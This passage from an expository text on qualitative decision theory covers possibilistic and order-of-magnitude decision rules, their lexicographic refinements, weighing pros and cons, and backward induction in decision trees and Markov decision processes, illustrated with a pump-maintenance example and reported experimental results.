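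Order-of-magnitude rules also had trouble with strict dominance, and we can treat them the same way, by listing every state's contribution instead of keeping only the largest. Running on had contributions of order 1 from a crack and 0 from wear. The contract lowers the contribution from wear to −1, so the contract is now worth having. The two inspections still tie because their costs of 6 and 9.5 both round to order 0. This rounding removes the difference from every entry in the list, so sorting the entries can't recover it.

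In the example of the thousand small faults, whether this helps depends on how the operator groups them. With the faults in 100 groups of 10, the original calculation tied buying the insurance with refusing it. The refined comparison correctly favors buying, because buying has one contribution of order 0 and refusing has a hundred. But if the operator lists the faults one by one, the premium still has a higher order than any of them, so the operator refuses the insurance however many faults there are.

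### Back to expected utility

Expected utility multiplies and adds, while the refined rules only sort and compare. The two methods agree if the numbers are far enough apart. Let φ turn each grade, whether of possibility or of badness, into a number from 0 to 1. Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues (2016), in *Lexicographic Refinements in Possibilistic Decision Trees*, give a condition on φ that also covers plans with several steps. For a single decision with $n$ states, it requires that whenever grade α is higher than grade β,

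$$\varphi(\alpha)^2>n\,\varphi(\beta).$$

This works because the product of a state's two numbers is at least $\varphi(\alpha)^2$ when its lower grade is α and at most $\varphi(\beta)$ when its lower grade is β. The second bound holds because the other number can't exceed 1. Even $n$ states whose lower grade is β therefore add up to less than one state whose lower grade is α. The same spacing ensures that the higher grade decides when the lower grades are equal.

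For the pump, $n$ is 3. The condition holds if we replace the grades 1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1 with 1, $10^{-1}$, $10^{-3}$, $10^{-7}$, $10^{-15}$ and $10^{-31}$, and leave 0 as it is. Adding the products for the worn and cracked states gives

$$\text{run on: } 10^{-1}\cdot10^{-3}+10^{-15}\cdot1=10^{-4}+10^{-15},$$
$$\text{run on with the warranty: } 10^{-1}\cdot10^{-3}+10^{-15}\cdot10^{-1}=10^{-4}+10^{-16}.$$

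The second total is smaller, so the warranty is worth having. The weights for the three states (1, $10^{-1}$ and $10^{-15}$) don't add up to 1, but dividing each by their sum turns them into probabilities without changing any ranking.

Fargier and Sabbadin's main result is that the refined rule ranks acts exactly as expected utility does when the numbers are widely spaced. The ranking is therefore complete and transitive, and it satisfies the sure-thing principle and strict dominance. The decision maker never has to supply the numbers, because any that are spaced widely enough give the same ranking. The input is still ordinal, although the decision maker must put likelihood and value on one scale. Because there are finitely many states and grades, ordinary real numbers are enough, without the infinite tiers that some lexicographic utilities need.

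*Relationships between qualitative and quantitative scales for aggregation operations* extends the approach to the Sugeno integral, a median-like formula that includes the pessimistic and optimistic rules as special cases. The refined version is a Choquet integral with widely spaced values. The Choquet integral is the formula used in Schmeidler's rule for non-additive probabilities.

### Big-stepped probabilities

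The probabilities in these formulas are big-stepped: each state outweighs all the less probable ones together. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for example, these are the events from least to most probable:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| State 3 | 0.1 |
| State 2 | 0.3 |
| State 2 or 3 | 0.4 |
| State 1 | 0.6 |
| State 1 or 3 | 0.7 |
| State 1 or 2 | 0.9 |

Of any two events, the more probable is the one that contains the most probable state belonging to only one of them. Probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 therefore give the same order.

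Possibility theory can't distinguish "state 1" from "state 1 or 3". Both are fully possible, and both are equally certain, because state 2 is the most plausible way for either to be false. Big-stepped probabilities do distinguish them, giving the first 0.6 and the second 0.7. Dubois and Fargier prove that if such probabilities put the individual states in the same order as possibility does, they never reverse a strict comparison made by possibility or by necessity, so they only break ties.

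Some states may also be equally probable, as when four states have probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. It then matters how many of the most probable states each event contains. "State 1 or 2" contains two of them and "state 1, 3 or 4" contains only one, so the first event is more probable, by 0.8 to 0.6.

Big-stepped probabilities alone do not make a decision rule qualitative. With the same probabilities, likely dominance accepted an act that gains 1 in the first state and loses 1,000 in the others. The refined pessimistic rule can reject this act because the second state combines a fairly high possibility with a very bad outcome. The refined rule therefore weighs likelihood against value, but only in large steps.

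### Whose probabilities and utilities?

Preferences that satisfy the conditions of expected utility are consistent, but the probabilities and utilities behind them may not fit the problem. With the numbers we used for the pump, a crack has a probability of about $10^{-15}$, while the real figure is 0.005. A loss of 30 is $10^{28}$ times as bad as a loss of 6, so someone with those utilities would accept a loss of 6 to remove a one in $10^{27}$ chance of losing 30. The refined rule thus agrees with some expected utility maximizer, but the firm would not want to use that maximizer's probabilities and utilities to make decisions about its pump.

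The wide spacing also keeps small advantages from adding up, so the operator with a thousand separate faults still refuses the insurance. Smaller steps would fix the problem, but the operator would then have to specify their size, so the input would no longer be ordinal.

The repair also makes decisions depend on how states are listed. When states are equally possible, the refined rule counts them, which amounts to giving them equal probabilities. Suppose an operator considers a failed bearing and a failed seal fully possible and equally expensive, and can have free cover for one of them. The refined rule ranks the two covers equally. If the operator instead lists "left bearing" and "right bearing" as separate states, cover for bearings prevents two bad states and cover for the seal prevents one, so the refined rule favors the bearings, although nothing about the machine has changed. The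 original pessimistic rule ranks the covers equally however the operator lists the faults.

An operator who says that several states are equally possible may mean that they are equally likely, or may have no idea how likely each one is. In the first case, counting the states is a sensible way to break ties if the list divides them evenly. In the second, the result depends on how someone happened to write the list.

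### Other ways to break ties

A simpler repair uses the optimistic rule to break ties left by the pessimistic one. It ranks a gamble between the best and worst outcomes above the certainty of the worst, as most people would want. Godo and Zapico show in *Lexicographic Combinations of Preference Relations in the Context of Possibilistic Decision Theory* that the possibilistic version of Giang and Shenoy's theory amounts to a combination of this kind, although Giang and Shenoy had denied it.

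This method still uses only two numbers for each act. If all states are fully possible, acts with utilities (0.2, 0.3, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.8, 0.9) have the same worst and best outcomes, so they tie even though the second dominates the first. Weng points out that a scale with $m$ grades gives at most $m^2$ such pairs. With 11 grades that is 121, far fewer than the number of gambles in his example.

Weng's own refinement keeps sorted sequences of grades for the chances of the best and worst prizes. It breaks the tie between a guaranteed second-best outcome and a gamble that might also yield the best, correctly ranking the gamble higher. It is less helpful when a gamble could turn out better or worse than the alternative. With five possible outcomes, for example, the choice might be between the middle one for certain and a gamble in which the second-best and second-worst are equally possible. The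 optimistic version of Weng's order ranks the gamble higher, the pessimistic version ranks the sure outcome higher, and the neutral version leaves them incomparable. The user must therefore choose an attitude in advance, which was one of Giang and Shenoy's complaints about the original possibilistic rules.

Weng suspected that his rule, like Fargier and Sabbadin's, was a form of expected utility. Ben Amor and colleagues argue that it can't be, because it deletes duplicates. Suppose three states are fully possible. One act has the worst outcome in two of them and the best in the third, while another has the worst in one and the best in two. With duplicates deleted, both acts leave the best and worst outcomes fully possible, so they tie, even if the second act dominates the first. Expected utility would count both bad states. Respecting strict dominance therefore requires the same counting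 that caused the difficulty with the bearings and the seal.

### Weighing pros and cons

Many everyday decisions involve a list of reasons for and against each option, with no explicit states or probabilities. *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features* (Dubois, Fargier and Bonnefon, 2008) applies the same ideas to such lists. Each argument, pro or con, has a level of importance on a shared scale, so a strong pro can outweigh a weak con. Each level is much more important than the one below it, and a group of arguments is as important as its most important member.

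They test their rules on three people:

- Luc is choosing between two holidays. The first has beautiful scenery, a strong pro, but is very expensive and involves a disreputable airline, two strong cons. The second is in a non-democratic region, a strong con, but has a tennis court, a pool and a disco, three weak pros.
- Lucy can stay at home or visit her brother's magnificent estate on the Riviera, where her sister-in-law will be mildly annoying.
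- Luka is choosing between two gyms that are equally and extremely expensive. The first is also inconveniently located, a con of medium importance, and has a squash court, a weak pro.

A cautious rule compares the options' strongest pros and, separately, their strongest cons. It favours the scenic holiday for Luc, because the two holidays' strongest cons are equal and only the scenic one has a strong pro. It can't favour visiting the estate for Lucy, because staying at home has no cons. For Luka, it favours the inconvenient gym, because that gym has a squash court and price is the strongest con of both gyms.

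A bolder rule pools a pro of one option with the cons of the other and follows the strongest argument. It sends Lucy to the Riviera. Luc and Luka get ties, because each has arguments of the highest importance on both sides. This is the drowning effect again. Three further rules refine this one by cancelling arguments before they compare:

- Cancel shared arguments: remove every argument that both options have, then follow the strongest one left.
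- Count separately: go down the levels until the options differ in their number of pros or cons. The option with more pros and no more cons, or with fewer cons and no fewer pros, wins. If one has both more pros and more cons, they are incomparable.
- Count the difference: at each level, subtract the number of cons from the number of pros. The option with the higher result at the first level where they differ wins.

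| Rule | Luc | Lucy | Luka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate comparison | First holiday | Incomparable | First gym |
| Strongest argument | Tie | Riviera | Tie |
| Cancel shared arguments | Tie | Riviera | Second gym |
| Count separately | Incomparable | Riviera | Second gym |
| Count the difference | Second holiday | Riviera | Second gym |

The rules between them give every possible answer in Luc's case. Under the last rule, the two holidays tie at −1 on strong arguments, since the first has one strong pro and two strong cons and the second has one strong con. The rule then breaks the tie by counting the weak arguments, three to none.

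Whether to count pros and cons separately or count the difference between them depends on whether a pro can make up for a con of the same importance. If it can't, Luc's holidays are incomparable, and they pass the small-improvement test. Adding a weak pro to the first holiday leaves the two incomparable, because the conflict is at a higher level of importance. As Dubois and colleagues point out, tossing a coin would not help Luc, because he would have some reason to regret either choice.

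They prove that counting the difference is the only complete and transitive rule that ignores shared arguments, keeps every strict preference of the strongest-argument rule, and leaves the order of single arguments unchanged. It does for arguments what the refined possibilistic rules do for acts, and it too can be written as a sum of widely spaced numbers. Luc's lists contain seven arguments in all, so we can give each strong argument a weight of 7 and each weak one a weight of 1. The first holiday then scores 7 − 14 = −7, and the second 3 − 7 = −4. A weight of 7 is enough because at most six weak arguments could oppose a strong one, but a longer list would need a larger weight.

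This makes the rule a special case of cumulative prospect theory, a model of choice that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. In that theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight than equal gains. Applied to arguments, the theory measures the importance of the pros and of the cons separately, then subtracts the importance of the cons from that of the pros. In the counting rule, a pro and a con at the same level have equal weight, so any extra concern about losses has to be expressed by giving the cons a higher level of importance.

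The rule also extends "Take the Best", a shortcut studied by the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein. Someone who uses it goes through yes-or-no features in order of importance and stops at the first that favors one option. If every feature has a different importance and lacking a good feature counts as a con, all three cancelling rules give the same answers as Take the Best. They also work when several arguments are equally important, which Take the Best does not allow.

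### How do people weigh them?

Bonnefon, Dubois and colleagues (2008), in *Qualitative Heuristics for Balancing the Pros and Cons*, compared the predictions of eight rules with the choices of 62 people in 33 situations. The arguments varied in importance, but nobody could measure precisely by how much. The rule that counts the difference level by level clearly predicted the choices best. Bonnefon (2006), in *Comparing sets of positive and negative arguments*, reports a similar result for seven rules. That study also had 62 participants and 33 situations, so the two papers probably analyze the same choices and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

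Dubois and colleagues report that counting the difference correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of about 2,000 decisions, and that it matched each participant's choices more often than any other rule did. When the strongest-argument rule strictly favoured one option, participants very rarely went against it. They sometimes judged two options incomparable, usually where counting separately also gives no ranking.

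These results are good evidence that people count arguments and let pros cancel cons, but weaker evidence that they treat a strong argument as outweighing any number of weak ones. Someone who gave strong arguments two points and weak ones one would also send Luc to the second holiday, by 1 point to −2. The two methods give different answers only when there are enough weak arguments to outscore a strong one. Given a choice between one strong pro and three weak ones, the point scorer picks the three weak pros and the counting rule picks the strong one. People's reluctance to go against the strongest argument favors the counting rule, but someone who thinks a strong argument is worth four weak ones would make the same choice. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to keep adding weak arguments and see whether people ever switch.

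## How well do qualitative rules work over several steps?

So far, the pump's operator has made one choice and then learned the outcome. Many decisions come in stages, and what happens at one stage affects what to do at the next. Suppose the pump has an alarm that sounds if and only if the pump is worn or cracked, and that it sounds early enough for an inspection to help. The operator can buy the cheap inspection now, or start the pump and decide after seeing whether the alarm sounds. A plan, also called a strategy or policy, specifies what to do in each situation that could arise.

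### Working backward

A decision tree represents such a problem as branching choices and chance events. To maximize expected utility, the operator works backward from the last decisions to the first. If the alarm sounds, running on has an expected cost of about 164 and the inspection costs 6, so the operator should inspect. If the alarm stays silent, the pump is sound and running on costs nothing. Waiting therefore costs 6 with probability 0.055 and nothing otherwise. Its expected cost is 0.33, much less than the 6 for inspecting now.

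This method, called backward induction, needs only one comparison at each decision point and avoids comparing whole plans. For example, a tree with seven decisions in a row, two options at each decision and two possible results of each option has 5,461 decision points but $2^{127}$ plans, about $1.7\times10^{38}$.

The shortcut is safe if a better continuation never makes the whole plan worse. Suppose that a plan reaches a certain decision with probability $p$, that A and B are the options there, and that C is whatever happens otherwise. With A, the plan is worth

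$$p\,EU(A)+(1-p)\,EU(C).$$

If A is at least as good as B, replacing B with A can't lower this sum, whatever C is. This property is called weak monotonicity. Expected utility also has a strict version, in which the plan with A is better than the plan with B if A is better than B and $p$ is above zero. Both versions are the independence condition applied to stages.

### Which rules allow it?

Fargier, Ben Amor and Guezguez (2012), in *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees*, checked several qualitative rules for weak monotonicity and found that most have it. The pessimistic rule takes the lowest of several grades, and raising one grade can't reduce the lowest. The order-of-magnitude rule takes the largest contribution to the expected cost, and reducing one contribution can't increase the largest. For every weakly monotonic rule, backward induction finds a best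 plan in polynomial time, meaning the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the decision tree.

| Rule | Weak version | Strict version | Finding a best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Yes | Yes | Polynomial |
| Pessimistic and optimistic rules | Yes | No | Polynomial |
| Giang and Shenoy's theory, in possibilistic form | Yes | No | Polynomial |
| Likely dominance | Yes | No | Polynomial, for one best plan |
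| Order-of-magnitude expected utility | Yes | No | Polynomial |
| Possibilistic Choquet integrals | No | No | NP-hard |

A rule that is quick to compute can still fail to identify the better plan. With the grades used earlier, the pessimistic rule correctly selects inspection after an alarm and continued running otherwise. But it gives this plan a value of 0.9, the same as inspecting now, although waiting costs nothing when the pump is sound and no more than inspecting now when it is faulty. The order-of-magnitude rule correctly favours waiting. An alarm has rank 1, so waiting has an expected cost of order −1, compared with order 0 for inspecting now.

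Two entries in the table need qualifying. The order-of-magnitude result applies only when all utilities have the same sign, so it doesn't cover combining a gain with a loss of the same order. Likely dominance changes when Fargier and colleagues adapt it to trees. The original rule compares two acts state by state, but the adapted one compares every possible outcome of one plan with every possible outcome of the other, ignoring which outcomes belong to the same state. As a result, the free warranty against cracks, which the necessity version of the original rule accepts, again counts as worthless. The combination "a bill of 30 with the warranty, nothing without it" has possibility 0.5, and so does the reverse, although neither could happen in any single state.

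### A tree that defeats backward induction

The exception in the table, the possibilistic Choquet integral, combines grades of possibility with numerical utilities. In its cautious form, it multiplies each step up in utility by the necessity of doing at least that well:

$$Ch(L)=\sum_i (u_i-u_{i-1})\,N(L\ge u_i).$$

Fargier and colleagues give an example that we can turn into a choice between two repairs after an alarm.

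| Repair | Possibility of a good result | Possibility of a middling result | Possibility of failure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1 (utility 1) | 0.5 (utility 0.51) | 0.2 (utility 0) | 0.653 |
| Overhaul | 1 (utility 1) | 0.6 (utility 0.5) | 0.1 (utility 0) | 0.650 |

The patch is worth 0.51 × 0.8 + 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.653, slightly more than the overhaul. At the start, an alarm has possibility 0.55. If there is no alarm, a good result is fully possible and failure has possibility 0.01. Nothing that follows an alarm can be more possible than the alarm, so the possibility of the overhaul's middling result drops from 0.6 to 0.55. This makes the plan to overhaul worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.675. The possibilities of the patch's middling result and failure were already below 0.55, so the plan to patch is still worth 0.653.

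Backward induction selects the patch, which gives the worse plan. At the start, the operator's best plan is to overhaul after an alarm, but once the alarm sounds, the patch looks better.

Without weak monotonicity, a program may have to search among whole plans. Fargier and colleagues prove that finding the best plan under either possibilistic Choquet integral is NP-hard, so no method solves every such problem in polynomial time unless P = NP. The difficulty comes from the number of plans, since the value of any one plan is still quick to calculate.

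### A second drowning effect

Fargier and Sabbadin's refinement removes the drowning effect for a single decision, but in a plan with several stages, a difference can disappear before anyone applies the refined rule.

*Lexicographic refinements in possibilistic decision trees and finite-horizon Markov decision processes* (Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of someone running a start-up. She advertises and will most plausibly remain unknown, which leads to a result with utility 0.8. She could also become famous, with possibility 0.4, and then either save her money or advertise again.

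- If she saves, results with utility 0.9 and 0.1 are both fully possible.
- If she advertises, the result with utility 0.1 is fully possible, but the one with utility 0.9 has possibility only 0.5.

The refined optimistic rule ranks saving above advertising if it is applied once she is famous. But the usual method first collapses each plan into a single possibility distribution over final results. Each path is as possible as its least possible step, and each result is as possible as its most possible path. The result with utility 0.9 then has possibility min{0.4, 1} = 0.4 if she saves and min{0.4, 0.5} = 0.4 if she advertises. The other grades also match, so the two plans have the same distribution, and any rule that uses only this distribution must rank them equally. Collapsing a plan with probabilities avoids this problem, because multiplying by 0.4 preserves the difference between 1 and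 0.5.

Ben Amor and colleagues therefore keep a list for each path, containing the possibility of every step and the utility of the final result. To apply the optimistic version, one sorts the entries in each list from lowest to highest, orders the lists from best to worst, and compares the two plans list by list. In the example, the paths on which she remains unknown are the best ones, and they tie. The next best are these:

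| Plan after fame | Steps and result | Sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Save | 0.4, 1, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.9, 1 |
| Advertise | 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 |

Both sorted lists begin with 0.4, and saving wins on the second entry. The pessimistic version is similar, but it subtracts each possibility from 1 and puts the worst paths first.

This comparison satisfies strict dominance and strict monotonicity, so backward induction works again. The program has to carry a sorted table of paths up the tree instead of one number, but the table never grows larger than the tree, and the program still runs in polynomial time.

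As with single decisions, the refined ranking agrees with expected utility when the grades are converted to widely spaced numbers, but each extra stage requires wider spacing. In a two-stage example with six grades, the lowest grade becomes about $10^{-91}$. With seven stages and two results per option, the fifth-highest grade would have to be below $2^{-4095}$, which is too small for the standard double-precision format, whose smallest positive number is about $2^{-1074}$.

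### How often does the refinement matter?

Ben Amor and colleagues generated random decision trees with two to seven decisions in a row, 100 trees for each length. Each decision had two options, and each option had two results. They drew utilities at random from ten grades between 0.1 and 1. One result of each option was fully possible, and the other received a random grade of possibility.

The plan found by the original optimistic or pessimistic rule was also best under the refined rule in at most 82 per cent of the trees tested, and less often in longer trees. Since the refinement only breaks ties, the refined rule could find a better plan among those tied with the original rule's choice in at least 18 per cent of trees.

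The refined method took longer, but its running time grew only in proportion to the number of decision points, and even the largest trees took no more than about three seconds on an ordinary computer. Replacing the grades with widely spaced numbers and maximizing expected utility was one and a half to two times as fast, at least in the optimistic case. But this shortcut found a best plan in fewer than 80 per cent of trees, because the computer had to round very small numbers.

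When many paths lead to the same situation, a Markov decision process is more compact than a tree. It lists the states a system can be in, the actions available in each, and how likely each action is to lead to each next state. In random problems of this kind, with 20 states at each stage and four actions in each state, the original optimistic rule found a plan that was best under the refinement at most 60 per cent of the time. The refined method was also no longer fast, because the number of paths doubles with each stage even though the description of the problem doesn't.

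In *Lexicographic refinements in stationary possibilistic Markov Decision Processes* (2018), Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues limit the computation by keeping only the most important paths and the first few entries in each. Keeping one entry of one path gives the original optimistic rule, and keeping more paths breaks more ties. They tested this on random problems with 25 states and between 5 and 25 stages. With 40 paths of 40 entries, the program took less than a second. With 200 paths of 200 entries, it found the same best plan as the full method about 90 per cent of the time. Agreement fell as the number of stages rose, but never below 70 per cent.

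The figures for the longest problems are hard to interpret. With two possible results at each of 25 stages, there are about 34 million paths from every state. The full method, as described, would have to store all of these paths for 25 states, which would take far more than the 8 gigabytes of memory on the computer used. The benchmark for those problems probably depends on a shortcut that the description leaves out.

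### Comparing rounded plans with the exact optimum

The possibilistic tests compare one qualitative rule with another. Marinescu and Wilson instead measured how much expected utility a person loses by rounding. They used influence diagrams, which are graphs of how decisions, chance events and values depend on one another.

Working backward requires their stronger ordering of order-of-magnitude values instead of Wilson's original one. Their program removes one variable at a time, starting with the last. Its running time can grow exponentially with how densely the variables are connected, as with exact influence diagrams.

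Marinescu and Wilson's first example is a standard problem about an oil prospector, who can pay for a seismic test before deciding whether to drill. The test has three possible results, one of which almost rules out oil. The best plan, with an expected utility of 42.75, is to take the test and drill unless that result occurs. They converted the exact numbers into powers of ε and counted the plans that tied for best.

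| ε | Size of one step | Plans tied for best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 128 |

With ε = 0.1, the prospector knows how to respond to each test result but not whether to take the test, although skipping it lowers the expected utility from 42.75 to 20. With ε = 0.001, the calculation gives no advice, because the problem has only 128 plans. In a second example, with three decisions, ε = 0.1 gives exactly the right plan. With ε = 0.001, four plans tie, with true expected utilities of 78.2, 63.2, 63.2 and −49.0.

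Marinescu and Wilson then generated random diagrams with five decisions and various numbers of chance events, 30 diagrams for each size. Three-quarters of the chance events had extreme probabilities, between 0.00001 and 0.0001 before scaling each set to add up to 1. The utilities were powers of ten from 1 to 100,000. For each diagram, they drew 100 plans at random from those tied for best and compared their true expected utilities with the exact optimum.

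When all the utilities were positive and ε was 0.5, the median plan fell short of the optimum by less than 10 per cent. The shortfall grew considerably at ε = 0.05 and 0.005, but the best sampled plan was almost as good as the optimum at every level of precision. Rounding therefore tended to keep a very good plan among those tied for best, but someone with only the rounded numbers could not identify it.

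A longer report by Marinescu and Wilson shows how the average shortfall depends on the probabilities. It uses ten diagrams of each size, again with positive utilities, and the ranges cover diagrams of different sizes.

| Share of chance events with extreme probabilities | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8–13% | 13–31% | 15–41% |
| Half | 8–17% | 20–42% | 28–55% |
| 95 per cent | 0.06–9% | 0.4–15% | 8–44% |

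Rounding did the least harm when nearly all the chance events had extreme probabilities, which fits the earlier finding that rank calculations work best when the numbers are far apart. But the good results in the first column require a lot of information, because with ε = 0.5 a person has to estimate every probability and utility to within a factor of two.

Mixing gains and losses made the results much less predictable. At ε = 0.5, the average shortfall was 0.006 to 0.02 per cent when 95 per cent of the chance events had extreme probabilities, but it reached 36 per cent in other diagrams. At the two coarser levels, the errors ranged over several orders of magnitude. Some of this variation may arise because Marinescu and Wilson measured error as a percentage of the optimum. If large gains and losses nearly cancel, the optimum can be close to zero, so even a small shortfall is a large percentage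 of it.

### Many small costs

When costs add up over time, rounding can hide large differences between plans, even without uncertainty. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in 3 steps or in 300, and each step costs 1. In rank arithmetic, the cost of each step and the total for either route all have order 0, so the robot has no reason to take the shorter one.

Bonet and Pearl (2013), in *Qualitative MDPs and POMDPs* (first presented in 2002), point out that applying ranks directly to a Markov decision process usually gives every state except the goal the same value, so the values can't guide the choice of action. Polynomial-time methods don't help, since they would only find one of the many tied plans quickly.

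Their solution turns the ranks back into polynomials in ε and keeps the coefficients. The two routes then cost 3 and 300 before discounting, which makes later costs count for less. Bonet and Pearl prove that the standard method for solving Markov decision processes still works with these polynomials. The method repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of its successors, and it finds the best plan among those that always take the same action in the same state. They also extend the approach to problems in which the decision maker can't observe the state directly and has to update a ranking of the possibilities, but they report no experiments.

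The coefficients have to come from somewhere, and Bonet and Pearl supply them by a convention that gives states of equal rank equal probability. For the pump, whose states have ranks 0, 1 and 2, it gives these probabilities:

$$P(\text{sound})=1-\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2,\qquad P(\text{worn})=\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2,\qquad P(\text{cracked})=2\varepsilon^2.$$

The probabilities add up to 1 and have the right orders. But at ε = 0.1, the probability of a crack is 0.02, four times the true figure, and the expected cost of running on rises from 9.0 to 32.7. Bonet and Pearl treat ε as very small and unknown, so they wouldn't use the formula to estimate a cost. But when two plans have the same order, the formula's coefficients can decide between them, even though the operator gave no information about those coefficients.

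### What random problems leave out

Random problems are good for measuring running time, which depends mainly on the number of states, options and stages. They can also show that an effect isn't confined to a few contrived examples. For instance, ties are frequent in Ben Amor and colleagues' random trees.

These tests can't establish how often ties occur in real decisions, because the frequency depends on how the problems are generated. Many more plans would tie with two grades instead of ten, and fewer would tie with hundreds. Real options are also less varied than random ones. An engineer comparing two maintenance schedules that differ in only one visit is more likely to face a tie than someone comparing two random plans. Marinescu and Wilson's utilities, however, made some comparisons unusually easy. Any two different values were at least a factor of ten apart, so their tests never included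 a choice between guaranteed costs as close as 6 and 9.5.

The possibilistic tests also don't show whether the refined plans are better in practice. They measure how often one rule's choice is best under another. We can't calculate from grades alone how much a person would lose by following the original rule. Marinescu and Wilson could measure this loss because they started with exact numbers.

But these tests leave out the main reason for using ranks, which is that people often don't know the exact numbers. The exact method used the true probabilities, and the rank method used correctly rounded versions. An engineer who put the chance of a crack at 0.0005 instead of 0.005 would calculate an expected cost of 2.25 for running on and skip the cheap inspection. That engineer might also give the crack the wrong rank, and none of these experiments measured which mistake would cost more.
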